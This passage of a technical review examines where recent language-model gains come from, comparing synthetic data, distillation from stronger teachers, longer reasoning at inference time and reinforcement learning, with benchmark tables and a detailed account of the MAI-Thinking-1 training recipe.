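| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 billion, 1 trillion | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

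The model's own text thus gave 42% to 58% of the benefit of more real text. Automated fact-checking flagged errors in 6.5% of the documents written at the largest scale, compared with 1.8% of real ones. The synthetic text brings in no outside knowledge. Yang and colleagues propose that it helps because ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and misses what related documents have in common, which the new documents make explicit. The improvement at the larger budget is only about a point, but it is good evidence that a model can improve by training on its own text. Developers can also do without synthetic text at this stage, as the makers of MAI-Thinking-1 did.

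### Reasoning traces from stronger models

The gains are much larger when a model is trained on reasoning written out by a stronger model. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 experiments that the OpenThoughts project ran on how to produce such data. In a typical experiment, the researchers changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

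Surprisingly, programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, while a mixture of 16 sources gave 36.4%. Checking the answers did not help either. With mathematics questions, keeping only the answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0%, compared with 41.6% for a random half and 41.9% for all of them. This agrees with the *s1* result, where about half the training solutions were wrong. Checking seems to matter less when the teacher is strong and the student is mainly learning how to reason at length.

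The final set, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples, with 16 answers per question. SFT on it raised the model's average over 12 tests from 24.0% to 55.3%, and its AIME 2025 score from 8.0% to 53.3%. AceReason-7B, a model of the same size trained with RL, averaged 52.9%. As with *LIMO*, part of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

This gain clearly came from a stronger teacher, since QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote the answers. DeepSeek-R1, an even stronger model that was also available, beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on a graduate-level science test and by 23 on an engineering entrance exam, yet students learned more from QwQ-32B. With programming questions, they averaged 44.2% after learning from QwQ-32B and 42.3% after learning from DeepSeek-R1.

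Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether such data helps more in pretraining. The NVIDIA-led team pretrained four eight-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only general text. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens were reasoning examples, taken from a small set of high-quality traces, a large and varied set, or both. All four went through SFT on the high-quality traces, and two went on to RL. The team used harder tests after SFT, so the average scores below are comparable only within a column.

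| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 | not run |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 | not run |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Adding the high-quality traces to the large set made no difference immediately after pretraining, but it added 4 points after SFT. On AIME 2024, the model with both sets reached 45.2% after RL, compared with 12.3% for the model pretrained without reasoning data. When Akter and colleagues gave that weaker model twice as much SFT data, its average after SFT rose only to 34.0%, still behind all the others. They conclude that SFT cannot make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining. However, they tested only a single doubling, and a much longer SFT stage might still close the gap.

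Part of this gain also came from stronger teacher models, which generated the high-quality traces (an OpenThoughts set). The large set on its own helped more than those traces did, but it was also far bigger and covered more subjects. Variety helped in pretraining, while narrow, high-quality data helped in SFT, so the best data for one stage may be a poor choice for another.

### Using a finished model to guide pretraining

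A strong model can also judge what a new model writes. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) brought this feedback into pretraining. They cut a document at some point and collected several versions of the next 128 tokens: the original text, sometimes a rewrite by a strong model, and up to 16 attempts by the model being trained. A judge model scored the versions, and training raised the probability of the best one relative to the worst.

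They applied this to a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, in separate runs for quality, factual accuracy and safety. Compared with continued ordinary pretraining, factuality rose from 44.0 to 57.6 and safety from 75.5 to 91.1. In the quality run, a judge preferred the new model's text to the starting model's in 86.3% of cases. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the attempts during the quality and factuality runs and marked many of the tests, so some of these gains may reflect its preferences. On standard multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, the quality run scored 50.8% and ordinary pretraining 46.8%.

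Tan and colleagues argue that this is not distillation, because the model from the safety run beat the much larger Llama 3.1 8B base model on safety and quality. That comparison is not decisive, because the judge in that run was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training. Their other experiments are more informative. Imitating the strong model's rewrites barely changed the quality of the text, while learning from 16 judged attempts improved it a great deal. When the model trained on single attempts of its own without a judge, it produced meaningless strings. So the model did improve by training on its own text, but only when a stronger model chose which text it learned from.

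The same work includes a mid-training method in which the stronger model contributes more. That model, GPT-OSS-120B, inserted reasoning steps into ordinary documents, and Llama-3-8B learned from these through SFT and then RL. After a final stage of RL on mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B averaged 38% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% when the base model received only that final stage.

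### Distillation between companies

If a student model can learn this much from a teacher model's text, a company can train its own model on text from a competitor's. Von Werra calls distillation "the great equalizer" and concludes that no laboratory selling access to its best model can stay ahead for long.

The US government has treated this as a security matter. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

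Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Such documents are good evidence that distillation is common, but they cannot show how much of a model's ability came from it.

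In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert gives no figure for the uplift from distillation but thinks it is shrinking. Lambert says distillation matters mainly in mid-training and SFT, where about a million prompts with good answers can start a model reasoning or introduce it to a new field, such as research physics. Developers then go through a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running RL, and Lambert says RL now accounts for a larger share of the final performance. Lambert also considers the strongest models too expensive to use as teachers during RL, and thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

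The OpenThoughts result supports part of each position. A small student model that starts far behind can gain a great deal from a teacher's traces, so distillation could help a company catch up quickly in a new kind of task. But OpenThoughts used Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, as teachers and did better with the weaker one, so a developer may not need the best American model to get most of this benefit. Showing that distillation is the main cause of the narrowing gap would require comparing leading models trained with and without it. So far, the dispute rests on the judgements of officials and insiders.

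### Does a student only inherit its teacher's ability?

Critics of the data view often object that distillation copies ability without adding any. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) supports this for on-policy distillation of small models. Every student became more accurate with a single attempt, but none did better than it could already do in many attempts before training, and all stayed below the teacher. The gain came from problems the student could already solve sometimes, so distillation mostly made its existing ability more reliable.

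Other experiments show that a student can outscore its teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six tests, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student needed a modified form of on-policy distillation to surpass the teacher, because the standard form left it with a lower score.

*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) found a similar effect in agentic tasks and explained it. A student that began much weaker than its teacher overtook it during training, then lost much of its lead as training continued. The teacher's signal mostly corrected the student's bad decisions at first, but it increasingly discouraged good decisions that the teacher would not have made. The remedy was to switch off the teacher's signal when an action was part of a successful attempt and the teacher rated it less probable than the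 student did. Students trained this way beat the best checkpoints from ordinary distillation. The remedy requires knowing which attempts succeeded, so some of the extra ability came from feedback on the student's own attempts.

A student can also learn from several teachers, and can then cover more than any one of them. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* describes how the developers of KAT-Coder-V2 combined five specialised coding models into one. In self-distillation, a model learns from traces it produced during its own RL, without a stronger teacher.

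The strongest teacher is often not the best one, so students don't simply inherit ability. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring of four teachers was the least effective. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two four-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The student learned more from the slightly weaker one, whose token choices were closer to the student's. When the two models differ a lot, the student's answers can drift into text that the teacher would rarely write, where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that reusing answers the student wrote before training works better for such pairs.

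The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the whole chain of models. OpenThoughts needed a teacher that could already reason at length, and someone had to train the first such model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length through RL, without SFT on any reasoning traces. Von Werra accepts that RL may be the most efficient way to first obtain a new ability, which distillation then spreads to other models. On that account, better data can explain how most models learned to reason, but not how the first ones did.

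## The view that most of the gain is bought with longer reasoning at the time of use

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer as RL raised its scores, so some of its improvement may have come from working longer on each problem. A third view holds that RL mainly teaches a model to make good use of far more computation per answer, and that a model that had to answer briefly would lose most of the benefit. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford made the fullest case for this view in October 2025, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

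The source of the gain matters because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but pays for long reasoning with every answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord guesses that RL added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much computation per question. Ord also argues that further RL is a more expensive way to raise scores than further reasoning. The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs, but that the cost burden may fade because the price of a given score has fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a similar rate.

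### Ways to spend computation on an answer

The most direct way to use more compute at the time of use is to have the model write a longer reasoning trace. Each token can build on everything before it, so a longer trace gives the model room to break a problem into steps, check a result or abandon a bad approach. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods, such as sampling many answers in parallel, searching a tree of partial solutions, and having the model correct itself over several turns.

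If a model makes several attempts, something has to turn them into one answer. A vote does this without any checker, by returning the most common final answer. Take a question with two possible answers and a model that gives the right one in 60% of its attempts. Over five independent attempts, the right answer wins if it appears at least three times, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%.

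If the model is right in 40% of attempts, the same calculation gives 32%. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, whether or not it is correct. With 101 attempts, the vote would be right about 98% of the time at a 60% success rate and about 2% of the time at 40%. A test split equally between questions the model gets right in 60% of attempts and questions it gets right in 40% would score 50% with either a single attempt or a vote.

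Voting works better when a question has many possible answers, because wrong attempts tend to give different answers. The right answer can then win with only 30% of the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets as many. This probably helps explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's consensus score on AIME 2024 was nearly 9 points above its single-attempt score.

With a reliable checker, such as a test suite, one success is enough. The model that is right in 40% of attempts then succeeds 92% of the time in five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵), compared with 32% under a vote. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how far this can go. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. On most tasks, the share of problems solved at least once, c, roughly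 followed the curve

c ≈ exp(a · k^b),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite results (a = −1.84, b = −0.21) would reach about 65% at 1,000 attempts, so quadrupling the cost would add about 9 points.

Without a checker, most of this benefit is lost. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at competition mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they selected one answer per problem by vote or with learned reward models, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Some of the rare right answers were probably lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got 57% of the mathematics problems right at least once in 10,000 tries, yet no Pythia model solved any competitive programming problems,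 where a program has to pass tests. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code, but guessing could explain part of the difference.

A checker can also guide a solution while the model is still working on it. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested two methods on competition mathematics with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model. In the first, they used a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, to steer a search towards promising partial solutions. In the second, they fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers. Revision tended to suit easier problems, where the first attempt is often nearly right, while harder problems did better with fresh attempts or search. When they chose the method according to each question's difficulty, they used about a quarter of the computation and still beat the standard approach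 of picking the best of many independent attempts. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

Snell and colleagues also compared giving a small model more inference computation with using a larger model. Suppose the small model takes P computation to pretrain and I to run over its lifetime, and a model 14 times larger takes 14P + 14I. With the same total, the small model can spend 13P + 14I on inference, which is 14 + 13P/I times its normal amount. That multiple is 144 if pretraining takes ten times as much computation as running the model, but only about 15 if running it takes ten times as much as pretraining. When the multiple was large, the small model often beat the larger one. On the hardest questions, however, extra inference helped very little, and more pretraining worked better.

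In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern similarly argued that search in general raises a score at once but the gains soon level off, so further progress needs a better model. How soon they level off depends on the method and the test. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model, with help from a process reward model, outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared well-known methods on eight open models in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* and found that none was best everywhere.

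Developers can also have several agents divide a task or check one another's work, as NVIDIA did to raise Nemotron 3.5 Super's scores on agentic tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate prompts, and developers will probably start training agents to work together instead. A team uses many more tokens than one agent, so a fair comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens as the whole team.

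### Scores against tokens in 2026

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind for independent attempts. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and allowed them far more tokens than most evaluators do. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and when its context grew too long, it summarised its earlier work and carried on.

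The table gives averages over the six models. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines, and HealthBench contains clinical questions.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain from extension (points) | One long attempt (%) | Ten shorter attempts with the same total budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
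| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because the extended budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far below the gain on FrontierMath. The clearest plateau was on HealthBench, where using more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The gains also varied a lot between models, and only 12 problems came from FrontierMath.

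The last column gives pass@10, which overstates what a user would get, because the user would still need a way to find the right attempt. The scores for single long attempts are also overstated, because they are based on the best answer the model submitted along the way. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

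A checker made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. Someone with a new question of this kind usually has no checker, so the smaller figure is the better guide to what they could gain.

Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. This fits Ord's view that training has taught models to use long reasoning productively, although the newer models also differ from older ones in pretraining and data.

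### Ord's division of the gain

To find out how much of the gain depends on longer reasoning, Ord used Epoch AI's test results to compare Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Ord assumed that Anthropic had made the newer model by applying RL to the older one, which Ord calls the base model. Anthropic had already post-trained the older model and released it as a product, so it was not a base model in the usual sense.

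1. Ord plotted the scores of Sonnet 3.7 at different reasoning budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line.
2. Ord placed the older model on the same chart. It fell slightly below the line.
3. The vertical gap between the older model and the line is the gain at equal tokens, which Ord credits to RL.
4. The remaining rise along the line, up to the newer model's longest reasoning, is the gain from longer reasoning.

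| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92 |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, the longest traces had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. A gain of 28 points from a 30-fold increase is about 19 points for every tenfold increase, or just under 6 for every doubling. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

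The 92% figure for the mock AIME partly results from fitting a straight line. Scores must stay between 0% and 100%, so an S-shaped curve would fit better near either end. Ord tried such a curve and reports that the gain at equal tokens was still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning.

Ord had pointed out earlier, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, that a straight line on such a chart is little evidence of how well the model reasons. Repeating attempts until one succeeds can produce a similar line, as it did for Brown and colleagues. Sonnet 3.7, by contrast, used the extra tokens to produce a single answer without a checker.

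### Why Epoch AI found an even split

Two months before Ord, Anson Ho and Arden Berg analysed the same pair of models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and concluded that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. Their result differs from Ord's partly because the two analyses use different units and partly because they separate training from reasoning differently.

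Ho and Berg measured *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more pretraining compute an older model would have needed to match a newer one. They estimated it from a fitted curve of test scores against pretraining compute. For Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, the central estimate was around 10. These factors multiply, so if the model without extended thinking accounts for a factor of 3.2, extended thinking accounts for another 3.2, which is an even split. That split may be uneven in test points, because the same factor can add many points in the middle of a test's range and few near the top.

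They also credited training with everything that Sonnet 3.7 gained over the older model when extended thinking was off. But the newer model still wrote two to three times as many tokens in that mode. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, the extra length is worth about 6 to 9 points. Added to the 6 points at equal tokens, this gives Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking a lead of 12 to 15 points, or about 35% to 45% of the total of 34. Most of the disagreement on this test is therefore about whether to credit the gain from those extra tokens to training or to longer reasoning. Ord's division answers the narrower question better, because it holds the number of tokens fixed.

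Both results depend on the assumption about the older model. Ho and Berg thought it plausible because Anthropic had described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of Sonnet 3.5. If Anthropic also improved the pretraining or other data, RL accounts for less of the lead at equal tokens. As Ord notes, that would strengthen the conclusion that RL alone added little at a fixed length. It would also reduce the half that Ho and Berg credit to reasoning training.

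A larger uncertainty is how well the older model would have done with more tokens. Neither analysis includes a test of the older model reasoning at 30 times its usual length. If the extra length had added 10 points on MATH level 5, the newer training would be worth 6 points for short answers but 24 (34 − 10) for long ones. Ord counts the effect of training at the short length and attributes the rest of the gain to reasoning, which gives training the smaller figure. The *s1* experiment suggests that a model can learn to reason at length with little training, since a thousand examples produced much of the improvement, but the model still needed some.

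Ord's figures therefore show how much of the gain a user would lose by limiting Sonnet 3.7 to short answers, but not how much the model would have gained from long answers without the training. The figures come from one pair of models and three tests of mathematics and science, and nobody outside the leading companies has the data to repeat the analysis cleanly on later models.

### Longer reasoning or larger tasks

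Ord extended the argument to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). It uses data from METR, which measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ord used a chart to find each model's horizon at different levels of spending, then divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost.

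The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that rising spending partly drives the METR trend. The OpenAI figures may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from the prices of an older model, o1.

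Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that rising token use has two causes. A model may need more tokens for the same task, which eventually makes it too expensive, or it may take on a larger task, for which a person would also charge more. If a model starts completing eight-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks and uses eight times as many tokens, its cost relative to a human's has not changed. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this second kind, but illustrates the argument with invented data.

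AISI's measurements support part of each position. *More compute, more capability* found that, across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. That favours Redwood Research's reading. However, the trend is loose, and AISI's own rounded examples (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one) imply a much steeper rise. AISI also estimated how the token limit affects the best models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks, meaning the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task extends that horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is a sevenfold gain from a twentyfold increase in the limit, which looks more like Ord's diminishing returns. Many attempts finish well below the limit, though,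 so actual token use would rise by less than twentyfold.

Improvement at a fixed token budget is harder to reconcile with a strong form of Ord's view. AISI tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%. Better models therefore contributed far more on this task than a tenfold increase in tokens. But the models differed in everything from pretraining to agentic training, so the comparison doesn't show whether RL in particular helps mainly through longer reasoning.

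### Tasks where longer reasoning helps little or does harm

If longer reasoning were the main source of ability, it should help on most kinds of task. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on the tests that Epoch AI collects, and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests. Reasoning models did little better at tasks such as guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction. These tasks are harder to check automatically than mathematics, so developers may have trained less on them. Ho and Berg add that popular tests favour tasks with clear answers, where reasoning helps most, so the real share of unaffected work could be larger.

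Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and inserted irrelevant probabilities or pieces of code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with numerical distractions and to about 80% on those with code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier. In its reasoning traces, Opus 4 considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

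Gema and colleagues ran the experiment in two ways, which sometimes gave different results. In one, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let it answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers, but it did not fall like this when they set the amount of reasoning. On logic puzzles, most models did worse in their longer answers, yet several improved when told to reason more. The comparison of natural lengths probably overstates the harm, because a model may write more when it is already confused. The drop in Opus 4's accuracy appeared in both versions, so it is better evidence of harm. The researchers built these tasks to expose such failures, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate with longer reasoning.

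Longer reasoning can help a model draw conclusions from what it has seen, but it does little for a model that has misread the image. *SOMA* (2026) tests how well models understand body movements in first-person footage. Reasoning helped most with questions about motion, which often involve counting or comparing movements. On questions about the position of the body, most models barely changed or got worse.

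## The view that practice with feedback teaches new skills

A fourth view holds that models gain abilities after pretraining mainly by acting, receiving a score and adjusting. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned to reason at length using only its own attempts and a grader, without any reasoning traces to imitate. If this view is right, long reasoning is itself a skill learned through practice, and much of the best synthetic data is a record of earlier practice.

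Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the broadest case for this view. They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already trained on most of the human-written text good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Existing text also can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They don't think a fixed method of generating synthetic data will solve this, because an improving model will outgrow it. An agent that learns from its own interactions can keep producing useful data, since a stronger agent can attempt harder tasks.

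Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on someone's opinion of an answer. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what already looks good to an expert. If the reward instead depends on how the cake tastes to the people who eat it, a recipe that no expert would have chosen may score highest. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward, and argue that agents need such rewards to go beyond what people know.

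Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. This is good evidence that practice can take a system far beyond its starting data when the feedback is reliable. But a formal proof system checks every step almost instantly. The other rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest, such as exam results, a user's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material, are slower and noisier, so their claim about those fields is a forecast.

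Commercial language models also offer some support for this view. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and conclude that 18 months of gains came only from post-training and more RL. This is an outside analysis of a company that publishes little about its methods. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI feeds records of its agents' attempts back into mid-training. If so, the starting point for RL probably changed, and part of the gain came from synthetic data.

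### A model with no reasoning traces to imitate

A cleaner case is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books and papers, then mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion from the same collection. The company chose not to use model-written text and tried to remove it from the pages it collected. The language models it used to clean documents could delete passages but not add any. Some model-written text probably remained, since the web pages run up to September 2025.

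Microsoft AI started reinforcement learning for MAI Thinking 1 from a model that had seen no reasoning traces. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* justifies this with the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited." It argues that a model trained to imitate another stays tied to its teacher's design and adapts badly to new situations. The company offers the finished model as evidence but does not compare it with a distilled version, so the claimed advantage over distillation remains untested.

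The base model was still trained on a great deal of human reasoning. More than half of its pretraining tokens were code, and training passed over about 300 billion tokens of mathematics more than five times on average. For mid-training, Microsoft AI favoured documents with structured analysis over those that only state facts. The resulting base model predicted unseen mathematical text better than the base models of DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 4, about as well as Kimi K2's, and slightly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Supporters of the first view would expect RL to work well on such a model.

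### The training recipe

Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning (RL) to train three specialist models: one for mathematics, science and competitive programming, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the specialists' attempts and finished with a short stage of RL.

The science specialist practised on more than five million problems from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competitions and commercial suppliers, along with 160,000 programming problems with test cases. Microsoft AI estimated how hard the extracted problems were by having models of four strengths attempt them. When even the strongest model usually failed, a judge model compared its most common answer with the official one, and neither was labelled. If the judge chose the model's answer, Microsoft AI dropped the problem, because the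 official answer was probably wrong. So other models helped to select the practice problems, but MAI-Thinking-1 did not imitate their reasoning.

All three specialists were trained with a version of GRPO. Three features of the recipe bear on whether a model can keep learning from its own attempts.

Microsoft AI chose problems of middling difficulty for training. The model first made 16 attempts at a problem. If between 5% and 80% succeeded (1 to 12 attempts), it made a full group of 128. Microsoft AI trained on the group only if between 10% and 80% succeeded (13 to 102 attempts). This saves computation by skipping groups that would teach the model little.

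The rule also means that the model never trains directly on its hardest problems. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the first 16 attempts succeeds (1 − 0.98^16), but the full group will contain two or three successes on average, far below the 13 required. The problem becomes usable only after practice on easier ones has raised the success rate to around 10%. If practice teaches new skills under this recipe, it must do so in stages, with practice on each set of problems making the next set usable.

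Microsoft AI also had to keep the model's attempts varied, because RL tends to narrow them. It measures this variety by entropy, which it estimates as the average of −log p over the tokens the model writes, where p is the probability the model gave each token. It aims for an entropy of 0.3, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 74%.

The company controls entropy through GRPO's clipping limits. It lets a token's probability change by a factor between

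1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) + k,

before clipping removes the incentive to go further. With ε = 0.6, the lower limit is 0.4 and the upper limit is 2.5 + k. After each training step, k rises by 0.25 if entropy is below the target and falls by 0.25 if it is above, staying between 0 and 2.5. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise to 0.025 in one round when k is 0, and to 0.05 when k is at its maximum, compared with 0.012 under the usual limit. Microsoft AI found that this worked better than adding a reward for entropy. It also added a much wider outer limit of 50, because GRPO leaves some changes unclipped and these occasionally produced enormous updates.

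The third feature is the gradual increase in length. The model could write at most 8,000 tokens at first, and Microsoft AI doubled the limit four times, to 128,000. Early in training the model rarely benefited from long reasoning, so the low limit saved computation. Until the last increase, the company also subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

penalty = 0.25 × (share of attempts that solved the problem) × (length of the attempt ÷ maximum length).

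An attempt that uses half the allowed length loses 0.1 on a problem that 80% of attempts solve, but only about 0.01 on one that 10% solve. The model therefore learns to be brief on easy problems and can explore more on hard ones.

### Scores and changes in behaviour

Microsoft AI shows the scores during RL only as curves, without values. It describes the gains as log-linear over thousands of steps, which means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total amount of training by the same factor. The curves drop suddenly where numerical errors made a run collapse, after which the company restarted by fine-tuning on traces from the run. It tested the base model on how well it predicted text rather than on benchmark questions, so the exact gain from RL is not available.

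The table gives the final single-attempt scores, with an output limit of 256,000 tokens for the first three tests and a total context of 256,000 for the others. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. The other models' scores come from their developers, who may have used different harnesses and token budgets.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 (%) | DeepSeek V3.2 (%) | Kimi K2.6 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
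|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 93.1 | – | 95.6 | 99.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 82.4 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.7 | 83.3 | 89.6 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.5 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 58.6 | – | 53.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 59.1 | 65.4 |

These scores show that a model can become a strong reasoner without first imitating another model's reasoning, but not that it does better this way. MAI-Thinking-1 came close to Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro but trailed Kimi K2.6 on every test in the table with scores for both.

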